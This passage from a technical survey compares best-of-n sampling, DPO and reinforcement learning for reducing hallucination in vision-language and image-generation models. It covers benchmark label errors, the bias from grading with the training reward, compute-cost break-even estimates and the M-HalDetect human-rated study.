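Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's samples too alike, which is a problem for a developer who intends to keep using best-of-n. Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model that writes code, with GRPO and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. On the CodeContests benchmark, the chance that one attempt solved the problem rose from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts solved it fell from 54.1 to 51.6 per cent. They cite earlier work that found the same pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

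Their remedy is to train on the quantity that best-of-n uses, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples, or max@k:

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\max\big(r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_k)\big)\big]$$

In practice this means replacing each sample's reward before computing advantages. Take the four descriptions with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and let $k = 2$. Each description receives the sum of the highest rewards in the three pairs that contain it, divided by the total of six pairs, which gives 0.30, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.40. The two weakest descriptions now count the same, since neither has the higher reward when paired with one of the stronger two, and most of the encouragement goes to the best. The policy is penalised less for keeping varied attempts, as long as some of them earn high rewards. On coding tasks, the method raised max@k by up to 3.7 percentage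 points over the alternatives that Bagirov and colleagues tried.

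## How results are scored and what each method costs

Theoretical analyses compare methods by the reward they reach, but most experiments report scores on public benchmarks. These benchmarks replace human judgement with cheaper substitutes, such as existing image labels, an object detector or a language model. The substitutes can introduce errors larger than the differences between the methods.

### Yes-or-no questions about objects

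POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, using questions such as "Is there a tv in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein (2025) describe its construction in *RePOPE*. The benchmark uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object each picture contains. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects on the annotators' list and three about objects missing from it. POPE's three versions differ only in the missing objects. One picks them at random, another picks the most common objects in the dataset, and the "adversarial" version picks those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The adversarial version is usually the hardest, because a model that guesses from association will tend to answer yes.

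The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of objects present that the model confirms). A model that always says yes has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, so its F1 is 67 per cent.

POPE tests only whether a model can tell which objects are present in an image. It misses errors in position, number and attributes, which made up almost half of the hallucinations in the hand-corrected answers described earlier. It also does not test written descriptions, where many hallucinations occur.

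POPE's labels are also a problem. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models stayed between 86 and 88 per cent on POPE while improving on other tests. They reviewed 100 answers scored as wrong and found that the label was incorrect or disputable in as many as 20. Some cases depended on definitions, such as whether a truck counts as a car.

Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all 500 images in POPE. Among the questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3 per cent had the wrong label and 13.8 per cent were ambiguous, compared with 1.7 and 4.3 per cent of those whose official answer was no. One picture labelled "motorcycle" showed a scooter. When they rescored 17 models with the new labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. Only 1.3 points had separated the first model from the tenth on the original labels, so a lead of a point or two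 on POPE is weak evidence that one alignment method beats another.

Many models already answer more than 90 per cent of both kinds of question correctly, and better labels do not make the questions harder. *DASH* (2025) offers a harder test of the same type, DASH-B, built from pictures that had led several models to report an object that was not there.

### Hallucinations in written answers

CHAIR checks the objects named in a caption against the MSCOCO labels. Suppose the labels for a photograph list a cat, a suitcase, a bed and a book, and a model's caption mentions a cat, a suitcase, a bed and a handbag. One of the four objects mentioned is not on the list, so the CHAIR score is 25 per cent (lower is better). Object recall is the share of listed objects that the caption mentions, so it falls when the caption leaves some out. Here it is three out of four, or 75 per cent.

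If another model writes only "A cat in a suitcase", its CHAIR score is a perfect 0, but its recall is 50 per cent. A method that just teaches a model to say less will therefore seem to fix hallucination. Amirloo and colleagues note that papers commonly report CHAIR without recall, and they report recall instead. They also found that CHAIR and Object HalBench, a variant that adds a GPT model to help find invented objects, were very noisy. Both missed some invented objects, and neither measures other kinds of false detail.

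MMHal-Bench uses open questions and a language model as judge. The original judge is GPT-4, which is given the question, the model's answer, a reference answer written by a person and a short list of things in the picture, but not the picture itself. For a question about how many people were in an image, a model correctly answered that there were four people, "a man, a woman, and two children". The judge marked this as a hallucination because the reference answer gave only the number. The judge also missed real errors, such as when a model described a picture of the inside and outside of a backpack as showing a top view and a side view.

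Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with the text-only judge in 21 of 96 cases. They built MMHALBench-V, which keeps the questions and judging instructions but also shows the image to the judge, GPT-4o. They report that its verdicts were closer to people's, though they give no rate of agreement. The change can reverse a conclusion about whether training helped. After online DPO, one of their models fell from 2.95 to 2.88 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 2.94 with the judge that saw the image.

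LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) measures how helpful open-ended answers are. In one example, the model must say whether a photographed refrigerator contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. The original LLaVA model said yes, although the refrigerator held strawberries and yogurt separately. GPT-4 grades each answer against a reference, using a written description in place of the picture. A single grade covers accuracy, detail and style, so a fuller answer can get a better grade even if it contains an error.

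Helpfulness and hallucination scores can move in opposite directions. When Amirloo and colleagues trained a model on RLHF-V, its MMHALBench-V score rose from 2.75 to 3.26, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell by ten points and its object recall by four. Training on VLFeedback raised the LLaVA-Bench score by ten points but lowered the POPE score by almost five. Reporting only one of these scores could make either dataset look like a success or a failure.

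### Benchmarks for image generation

GenEval gives a model short prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of a green hot dog". Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, defined six tasks: one object, two objects, a number of objects, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. The scoring works as follows:

1. An object detector trained on MSCOCO looks for the objects named in the prompt.
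2. For prompts with a number, the program counts the detected objects. For prompts with a position, it compares the centres of the boxes around them.
3. For prompts with a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and asks CLIP which colour fits best.
4. The image passes only if everything in the prompt is correct.

In 2023 this scorer agreed with human annotators on 83 per cent of images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues knew of some weak points, including objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. The scorer also has trouble with unusual combinations. According to *Echo-4o* (2025), it often marks correct pictures of a green hot dog as wrong because it associates hot dogs so weakly with green. It may also reject a correctly drawn suitcase under a table because their bounding boxes overlap.

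These errors matter more as image models improve. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements on pictures from eight models. GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, a score of 44.8 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent from human judges. But it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, only 75.4 per cent, when people gave it 93.1. That 17.7-point gap is several times larger than the two or three points by which papers usually claim to beat earlier models. When the team added detail to the prompts before generation, people passed at least 94.8 per cent of the images from each of the four newest models, which leaves little room to measure progress. The team proposed a harder replacement, also called GenEval 2, on which the best of the eight models got 35.8 per cent of prompts entirely right.

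A later check in *EPIC* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The reviewer was a model, and because it looked only at failures, the check could not find images that GenEval had wrongly passed.

T2I-CompBench has longer and more varied prompts, such as "A child is playing with a toy airplane in the backyard". Its categories are colour, shape, texture, spatial and non-spatial relations, and complex scenes, and an extended version adds numbers and three-dimensional arrangements. The scorer varies by category. For colour, shape and texture, a model answers a question about each object and its attribute, and a program combines the answers. A language model wrote some of the prompts, and not all of them describe a picture. Kamath and colleagues quote one about wine whose "rich, complex flavors" delighted the palate.

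*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic scorers with human ratings of 2,400 images for these prompts. The benchmark's own attribute scorer had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.61 for colour, 0.69 for texture and 0.39 for shape. For left-right and above-below relations, the best scorer reached only 0.53, and no scorer was best in every category. The images came from old models, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, so agreement may be worse today.

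The study also found that CLIP scores fall in a narrow range. T2I-CompBench uses CLIP to score non-spatial relations, so results in that category vary little. In one later experiment, an untrained model and ten trained versions all scored between 30.5 and 31.6 in that category, while their colour scores ranged from 63 to 88. Differences in the average across categories therefore mainly reflect the categories whose scores vary more.

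*SANEval* (2026) reports a much worse result, with correlations of about zero between human ratings of 500 images and the scores from both GenEval and the extended T2I-CompBench. This is weaker evidence than the study by Kamath and colleagues, partly because SANEval is a rival benchmark. Its own scores also had a correlation of only 0.22 with the same ratings, or 0.10 without rounding the average rating, so the ratings may be part of the problem.

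Newer benchmarks mostly replace the detector with a vision-language model. Kamath and colleagues found that such a judge ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5 per cent of the time when it answered a separate question about each element of the prompt, against 92.4 per cent when it answered one question about the whole prompt. Relations between objects remain difficult for these judges. *UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 disagreements between people and a Gemini judge by cause, and 53 per cent concerned how objects were combined or related.

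### When the reward is also the test

A method looks better than it is when the scorer that guided it also grades it. Suppose a scorer's output is a picture's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation across pictures. If someone generates 16 pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean. Half of that gain is better quality, and the other half is error in the picture's favour. Grading with the same scorer would give the full gain of 2.5, while grading with a second scorer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would give 1.25 on average.

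Over-optimisation during training has the same effect. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an image model with several different rewards, one of which came from T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools. With that reward, DPO scored 57.8 on T2I-CompBench, against 53.9 to 55.7 with the others. On GenEval, which was not used in training, the same DPO model came second to one trained with another reward. GRPO gained no such advantage on T2I-CompBench, so the size of the effect depends on the method as well as the reward.

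For best-of-n, using the test to select the sample can change which method scores higher. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 new prompts. The version trained with GRPO on GenEval's score generated one picture per prompt, which was correct for 68.0 per cent of prompts. The original model generated 16 pictures per prompt. The selected picture was correct for 75.6 per cent of prompts when the test chose it, and for 58.8 per cent when a separate vision-language model chose from the same 16. Only the second selection method can be used when serving real users, because the test's result is not available in advance.

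A judge can also favour one side without being identical to the reward. Bhatnagar asked people to label the selected pictures and then compared their verdicts with those of two automatic judges:

| Judge | Best-of-16 correct | One GRPO picture correct | Lead of GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 |
| Detector, similar to GRPO's reward | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 |
| Vision-language model, similar to the selector | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 |

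The detector recognised 90 per cent of the correct GRPO pictures but only 79 per cent of the correct best-of-16 pictures. The vision-language judge passed 35 per cent of the wrong best-of-16 pictures and 19 per cent of the wrong GRPO pictures. A similar model had already chosen each best-of-16 picture over 15 others, so the remaining faults tended to be ones that such models miss. Bhatnagar recommends a judge that differs from both the reward and the selector, or a human check.

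### What each method costs

Best-of-n adds a cost to every request, while a developer pays for training only once. If $g$ is the cost of generating one output, $s$ the cost of scoring it and $T$ the cost of the whole training run, training becomes the cheaper choice after

$$M = \frac{T}{n(g+s) - g}$$

requests. The denominator is the extra cost of best-of-n over one output from the trained model.

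Tong and colleagues published timings that can be used to compare the computing time of DPO and best-of-n. For DPO, their model generated four pictures for each of 5,600 prompts, or 22,400 pictures. This took 1.51 hours, and scoring the pictures with HPS, a reward model trained on human comparisons, took another 0.83 hours. The whole run, including training, took 2.99 hours. Each picture therefore took 0.243 seconds to generate and 0.133 seconds to score. Best-of-4 generates and scores four pictures per request, which takes 1.504 seconds, 1.262 more than generating a single picture. Dividing 2.99 hours by 1.262 seconds gives about 8,500, so a developer who expects to deliver more pictures than that uses less computing time with DPO. With best-of-16, the threshold falls to about 1,900.

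The low figure makes sense because the DPO run itself began with what amounts to best-of-4 on 5,600 prompts. Generating and scoring those pictures took more than three quarters of the total time. The choice of reward model changes the threshold somewhat, since a slow scorer adds to the cost of both methods:

| Reward model | Scoring 22,400 pictures | DPO run | GRPO run | DPO cheaper than best-of-4 after | GRPO cheaper after |
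|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.08 h | 2.25 h | 2.55 h | 10,500 pictures | 11,900 pictures |
| HPS | 0.83 h | 2.99 h | 2.92 h | 8,500 pictures | 8,300 pictures |
| UnifiedReward | 1.80 h | 3.97 h | 4.03 h | 7,600 pictures | 7,700 pictures |

Tong and colleagues give the unit as GPU hours in one place and as time on eight A100 GPUs in another. The unit cancels, so the thresholds are the same either way.

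These runs were short, and longer training raises the threshold in proportion. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a picture took 1.75 seconds on one A100 and the selector added 0.04 seconds, so best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt. At that rate, for every 1,000 GPU-hours of training, a trained model must handle about 134,000 prompts before it uses less total GPU time than best-of-16. The GRPO model he tested needed about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of its code, which raises the threshold to 267,000 prompts. For a newer method that needs about 90 hours on faster GPUs, the estimate is 36,000. Even 267,000 prompts is a small number for a popular service, but a research group or a specialised tool could fail to reach it.

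The formula leaves out several costs:

- **Failed and trial runs.** $T$ covers one successful run. Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and values of $\beta$ before reporting their best DPO results. Ten runs as long as the one with HPS would raise the threshold from 8,500 pictures to 85,000.
- **The reward model.** Tong and colleagues used existing ones. A developer who has to build one pays for it under best-of-n, GRPO and this form of DPO alike. DPO on pairs labelled by people avoids that expense but has to pay for the labels.
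- **Waiting time.** With enough free GPUs, a service can draw all $n$ outputs in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one. The computing bill stays roughly the same, and the service needs more hardware at busy times.
- **Shared work.** A model that answers questions about images can encode the picture and the question once and reuse the result for all $n$ answers. Best-of-n then costs less than $n$ times a single answer, especially when the answers are short.

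The calculation also assumes that both methods produce equally good outputs. A developer who replaces the underlying model has to repeat the training and restart the count towards the threshold. Best-of-n can use the new model immediately, although its reward model may score the new outputs less reliably, as happened with GenEval's detector.

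## An early head-to-head judged by people: DPO against best-of-n on image descriptions

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, compared a form of DPO with best-of-n sampling on InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The task was to describe a photograph in detail, and people marked the errors. Both methods used the same human labels for training. According to the abstract, DPO cut hallucination by 41 per cent and best-of-n by 55 per cent. Human marking avoids the errors of CHAIR and of judges that never see the image, but the test was small, and the two setups differed in more than the method.

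### The labelled descriptions

InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs, 16,000 in all. It sampled them at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always takes the likeliest next token. Ten annotators, who had each scored at least 85 per cent on a training course, then marked the descriptions span by span. A span can be a whole sentence or part of one. The resulting dataset, M-HalDetect, has three main labels:

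- Accurate: the objects are in the picture, and the text describes them and their relations correctly.
- Inaccurate: an object is not there, its description is wrong, or an interpretation of the scene is implausible.
- Analysis: subjective commentary that the picture cannot settle, such as a remark that a street scene captures the bustle of city life.

Annotators could also choose "unsure" as a last resort. In a description of a van in a garage, they accepted the mentions of the van and the newspapers covering it but marked the mention of a second person standing nearby as inaccurate.

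The labels contain some noise. Annotators could skip a few words in a crowded sentence, and unmarked words counted as accurate. When two of the authors independently labelled the same ten images, they disagreed about some words, especially over whether a word was accurate or inaccurate.

### The reward model and subjective commentary

To build the reward model, Gunjal and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP's last layer with a classifier and trained it to predict each sentence's label. They counted a sentence as inaccurate if it contained any inaccurate or unsure span. They scored each description by averaging the log-probabilities that its sentences contain no hallucination. They reversed the sign in the published scores, so zero is perfect and higher is worse.

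They trained two versions. The two-class version, which treats commentary as accurate, classified 79.2 per cent of the held-out sentences correctly. The three-class version, which puts commentary in a separate "analysis" class, got 71.4 per cent right, but did about as well as the two-class version once they merged its "accurate" and "analysis" predictions.

In early trials the two-class version rated commentary very favourably. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the classifier is more confident about harmless commentary because it is easier to recognise than a correct factual statement. Since a description's score is an average over its sentences, best-of-n would then favour descriptions padded with commentary. Suppose a description has two factual sentences, and the classifier gives each a 70 per cent chance of being free of error. Its score is 0.36, where lower is better. Adding two sentences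 about the pleasant atmosphere, each rated 99 per cent safe, improves the score to 0.18, although the facts are no more reliable.

They therefore used the three-class version for selection and found the bias less of a problem. They do not say how a sentence of commentary is counted in the average, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias remained.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a classifier on spans instead of sentences. Its two-class version was right 83.9 per cent of the time, but someone had to mark where each span began and ended, so it could not score new text. More labels of the same kind would probably have added little, since a partly frozen reward model reached 74.7 per cent accuracy with half the training data and 74.9 per cent with all of it.

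### A DPO loss without pairs

M-HalDetect labels each description separately and contains no preference pairs. Gunjal and colleagues adapted DPO to this with a loss they call fine-grained DPO. Here $y$ is one labelled span, and $x$ is everything before it: the image, the question and the text so far. As before, $s(y)$ is the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model. The loss for the span is

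$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y)\big) & \text{if the span is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, s(y)\big) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.5. Every span starts with a loss of 0.69. If training makes an accurate span twice as likely, or an inaccurate span half as likely, its loss falls to 0.53. If an accurate span becomes half as likely, its loss rises to 0.88.

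Standard DPO has no such safeguard against making good text less likely. Unlike a ranked pair, the span labels also identify which words were wrong.

However, with this change, the proof that DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum no longer applies. The proof needs a second output to cancel the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$, but the modified loss uses a single span and in effect sets the term to zero. The study also does not show how well standard DPO would have performed. Gunjal and colleagues could have tested this by pairing the most and least accurate of the four descriptions of each photograph, but they report no such run.

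They tried one version of the loss that ignored commentary and another that penalised it as if it were inaccurate.

### What the human ratings showed

For the final test, people followed the same instructions to mark descriptions of 50 other MSCOCO images. The truthful share is the proportion of words, excluding commentary, that fall outside inaccurate spans.

| InstructBLIP version | Truthful share | Change in share of wrong words | Reward-model score (lower is better) |
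|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 0 | 0.71 | – | 0.97 |
| DPO ignoring commentary, temperature 0 | 0.83 | −41% | 0.48 |
| DPO ignoring commentary, temperature 1 | 0.75 | −14% | 0.72 |
| DPO penalising commentary, temperature 0 | 0.70 | +3% | 0.85 |
| DPO penalising commentary, temperature 1 | 0.58 | +45% | 1.03 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.82 | −38% | 0.36 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.87 | −55% | 0.26 |
| Worst-of-64 | 0.53 | +62% | 1.76 |

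The headline figures are relative reductions in error, calculated from the truthful shares. The untrained model got 29 per cent of its descriptive words wrong. DPO cut this to 17 per cent, a relative reduction of 41 per cent, and best-of-64 cut it to 13 per cent, a relative reduction of 55 per cent.

The worst-of-64 row is the best evidence that the reward model works. Gunjal and colleagues kept the description with the worst score instead of the best, and this change alone made a 34-point difference to the truthful share compared with best-of-64. InstructBLIP's descriptions of the same photograph must therefore vary widely in accuracy, and the reward model can separate the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones.

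Penalising commentary failed, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of commentary. If training makes that sentence less likely, the model may keep writing after it has run out of accurate things to say. They give no description lengths that would confirm this.

### Limits of the comparison

The 41 per cent figure holds only at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the truthful share after DPO was 0.75, which is a 14 per cent cut in the untruthful share. The paper's text describes the DPO outputs as sampled at temperature 1, but the results table lists the 0.83 under temperature 0. The table has no temperature 1 result for the model before DPO, so the 14 per cent figure compares random sampling after training with deterministic output before it, and probably understates what DPO achieved.

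The missing baseline also affects best-of-n. Its candidates have to differ, so they must be sampled at a temperature above 0, but Gunjal and colleagues expect InstructBLIP to hallucinate least at temperature 0. If they are right, a single random candidate would score below 0.71, and selection improved on that score by more than 16 points.

Fifty images are also too few to separate the methods. The results table has no margins of error, but an assumption about the spread gives an idea of their size. Suppose that the difference between two methods' truthful shares varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 50 images, the 95 per cent margin on the average difference is then about 0.055. On that assumption:

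- DPO and best-of-64 both beat the untrained model, by 0.12 and 0.16.
- DPO's lead of 0.01 over best-of-16 is far inside the margin. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,500 images.
- Best-of-64's lead of 0.04 over DPO is inside the margin as well, and so is its lead of 0.05 over best-of-16.

The study is therefore good evidence that both methods reduce hallucination and weak evidence about which reduces it more.

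The reward-model scores are not a fair way to compare the two methods, because best-of-n uses them to choose its descriptions. Best-of-16 scores well ahead of DPO (0.36 against 0.48, where lower is better), yet people rated the two almost the same. Gunjal and colleagues report a strong correlation between the scores and the human ratings, and across the twelve rows of their results table, which include two other models, the correlation is about −0.91. The score is therefore useful for a rough ordering, but it overrates descriptions that were selected with it.

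Gunjal and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model's whole language decoder, whereas for DPO they trained only the language head and the module that passes image features to the decoder. This gave the reward model more freedom to learn from the labels, which may account for some of best-of-64's lead.

Finally, the ratings did not cover completeness. Gunjal and colleagues measured a share of words so that a model could not win by writing nothing, but, as with CHAIR, a model can still improve its score by making only a few safe statements. They noticed signs of this in some outputs, which had become slightly more generic and possibly less precise. They took this as a hint of overfitting to the training objective and recommended separate reward models for descriptiveness and informativeness.

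### Using the reward model on other models

The reward model was trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions. Gunjal and colleagues also used it, without retraining, to choose among 16 descriptions from each of two other models. For mPLUG-Owl, the truthful share rose from 0.476 to 0.707, about the level of InstructBLIP without further training. For LLaVA, it rose from 0.805 to 0.834.

LLaVA's gain is the 15 per cent cut in wrong words reported in the abstract, but three points on 50 images could easily be chance. Its reward-model score improved much more, from 0.383 to 0.159. That is better than the 0.26 of InstructBLIP's best-of-64 descriptions, even though people rated those as more truthful, so this reward model's scores are not a safe way to compare different models. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that LLaVA started from a high level because its developers had trained it specifically to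 write detailed descriptions.

The abstract gives a cut of 57 per cent for mPLUG-Owl, but in the human ratings the share of wrong words fell from 52.4 to 29.3 per cent, a cut of 44 per cent. The reward-model score fell by 53 per cent, so that does not explain the abstract's figure either. The abstract that Gunjal and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2024 still has 57 per cent, but the 44 per cent from the human ratings is the better figure to use.

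### Why ranking may have come out ahead

Gunjal and colleagues expected best-of-64 to win. They argue that ranking can work on anything the model might write, while their DPO learns only from the descriptions in the training data. This resembles the theoretical argument about coverage, except that InstructBLIP itself had written all the training descriptions, so the data matched the policy well at the start and grew stale only as training went on. The team ran one round of labelling and training, and they acknowledge that developers usually repeat the cycle.

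The relative ease of judging, discussed earlier, is another possible explanation for best-of-64's advantage. The method also had 64 attempts at each description, and the advantage disappeared with 16, so the result depends on how much computation the developer is willing to use for each request.

Gunjal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n to approximate what reinforcement learning might achieve with the same reward model, which assumes that best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning results. They called best-of-n "prohibitively slow" for real use and proposed reinforcement learning as the next step.

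### What later work did with the data and the design

In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) of Scale AI later treated detection as sequence labelling, so that the detector itself finds where an error begins and ends. They first trained it on text with artificial errors, which reduced the number of human labels it needed. They then fine-tuned and tested it on the released version of M-HalDetect, which has 10,979 training samples and 3,164 test samples, somewhat fewer than the original paper describes.

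Finding the exact words that are wrong is still difficult for general-purpose models. *MHALO* (2025) tested nine multimodal models on this task, and the best averaged 40.6 per cent on a measure of overlap with the correct spans. A small model trained for it did much better. *HalLoc* (2025) adds 155,000 training samples labelled token by token. Its labels distinguish objects, attributes, relations and scene types, and cover short answers as well as descriptions.

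Other researchers kept the fine-grained labels but changed the form of DPO. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists a "dense" DPO trained on people's corrections of individual segments, which supply the preferred wording that M-HalDetect lacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) replaced human annotators with AI feedback and added a severity score for each error. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), these scores guide DPO training, so a serious hallucination can count for more than a slightly wrong colour.

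Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, found a way to use a reward model that takes less computation. Their method samples several candidates for the next sentence, keeps the best one and continues from there. With five candidates per sentence, it produced fewer invented objects than best-of-30 on whole descriptions. To see why, suppose a description has eight sentences, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being accurate, and the selector is perfect. A batch of 30 whole descriptions contains a flawless one 83 per cent of the time, while choosing each sentence from five candidates gives a flawless description 98 per cent of the time.

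Mañas and colleagues also measured completeness. With 30 candidates per sentence, their method cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score, which measures the rate of invented objects, from 15.1 to 4.5, but object recall fell from 81.3 to 76.0 per cent. When they added a second reward for recall and gave it three quarters of the weight, CHAIR was 7.7 and recall 81.6 per cent, so ranking can roughly halve the rate of invented objects without reducing recall.

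The comparison with DPO is less conclusive. It uses published CHAIR scores of 9.8 and 5.4 for two models trained with variants of DPO, but without recall figures or a clear account of how those models generated their text. The result for Llama-3.2-Vision, which its developers had already trained with DPO, is more useful. Ranking sentence by sentence cut its CHAIR score from 5.8 to 4.4, while recall fell by two points. This suggests the two methods can work together, at least by these automatic scores.

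*Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025) includes a blind human comparison on 300 pairs of images and prompts. People preferred captions from another guided search method to best-of-n captions 66.0 per cent of the time, and to unranked captions from the same model 69.7 per cent of the time. These figures are close, so plain best-of-n may have improved little on the unranked captions, though the annotators did not compare those two directly.

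Newer projects also address generic descriptions and subjective commentary. *VCap* (2026) uses a reward model that scores each caption separately for correctness, completeness and text quality. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes commentary from the task. Its guidelines for video captions, written with more than 100 film-makers and other professionals, allow only what a viewer can observe, because annotators may disagree on whether a scene is "inspiring". A model drafts each caption, a trained expert explains what is wrong or missing, and the model revises the draft until it is accurate. Each draft and its revision form a preference pair. Cen and colleagues used this data from about 4,000 videos for DPO and for methods that use more computation when the model runs, and found that both depend heavily on the accuracy and completeness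 of the experts' critiques.

Bhatnagar's comparison of best-of-n with GRPO for image generation, described earlier, has human labels and includes reinforcement learning, which Gunjal and colleagues did not test.

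## Experiments on models that answer questions about images

### Five methods on one model

The human-rated comparison of DPO and best-of-n left out reinforcement learning. Amirloo and colleagues included it in 2024, when they aligned one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, in five ways: DPO, online DPO, DPO on a mixture of stored and new pairs, PPO and RLOO. RLOO is simpler than PPO because it needs no value model. Instead, it samples several answers to each question (four in this study) and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

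Every method used images and questions from POVID, but the feedback differed. DPO used POVID's own pairs, in which GPT-4V had inserted errors into reference answers. For online DPO, a larger model, LLaVA 1.6-34B, judged new answers from the policy. PPO and RLOO used a reward model that the team trained on VLFeedback's GPT-4V grades.

| Method | Source of feedback | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall | MM-Vet |
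|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | – | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| DPO | POVID pairs | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5 | 40.6 |
| Online DPO | 34B judge | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 43.3 |
| Mixed DPO | POVID pairs and 34B judge | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 42.8 |
| PPO | VLFeedback reward model | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 40.5 |
| RLOO | VLFeedback reward model | 87.2 | 2.72 | 78.7 | 64.6 | 42.3 |

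Higher is better in every column. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning, and the team used it mainly to check that alignment had not damaged these abilities.

DPO and PPO had similar scores except in object recall, where DPO gained five points and PPO lost one. DPO was half a point ahead on POPE, PPO was about a point and a half ahead on LLaVA-Bench, and their MMHALBench-V scores were almost identical. RLOO did worse than PPO on every measure except MM-Vet. Amirloo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning did not reliably beat the much simpler DPO.

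Small gaps in these scores mean little, because the paper gives the unaligned model's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.9 in one place and 79.0 in another, a bigger difference than the one between DPO and PPO. The team also searched widely for good settings for DPO and its online versions and reported the best results, but describes no comparable search for reinforcement learning.

The different sources of feedback are a more serious problem. DPO on VLFeedback's pairs raised the LLaVA-Bench score sharply and lowered the POPE score. PPO, with a reward model trained on the same grades, left the LLaVA-Bench score roughly unchanged and raised the POPE score. The results differ possibly because GPT-4V wrote about 37 per cent of the answers in VLFeedback, so DPO could learn to imitate a stronger model, whereas PPO could only reinforce answers that LLaVA itself wrote.

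The images and questions also differed between those two runs. Amirloo and colleagues point out that the models trained with PPO and RLOO never saw POVID's answers, yet changed in much the same way as the model trained with DPO on POVID. They take this as a sign that the choice of images and questions strongly affects the result. Object recall was an exception, rising with DPO but falling with PPO and RLOO.

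### What the reward models had learned

The team first tried a reward model trained on POVID's pairs, but both PPO and RLOO were unstable with it and the policy's answers collapsed. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 99 per cent of the POVID pairs held out from training, but in only 34 per cent of RLHF-V's pairs, which is worse than guessing.

The likely cause, according to Amirloo and colleagues, is how the two datasets were built. The edited answers are the rejected ones in POVID but the chosen ones in RLHF-V. A reward model can therefore score almost perfectly on POVID by preferring unedited text, without using the image, but the same preference gives the wrong answer on RLHF-V. When the researchers trained an earlier version of LLaVA on RLHF-V, its accuracy on POVID was only 12 per cent, which supports this explanation.

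| Scorer (share of pairs ranked correctly) | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model trained on POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| 7B reward model trained on POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| 7B reward model trained on VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, prompted to judge | 93% | 82% | 79% |
| LLaVA 1.6-34B, prompted to judge | 99% | 94% | 91% |

DPO improved the model's hallucination scores with the same POVID pairs that had ruined the reward model. This may be because DPO only changes how likely the policy is to write answers like those in the pairs. PPO trains the policy to write whatever answers the reward model scores highly. The policy's own answers contain none of the GPT-4V edits that this reward model had learned to score, so their scores may have been close to arbitrary, and PPO would have optimised them anyway.

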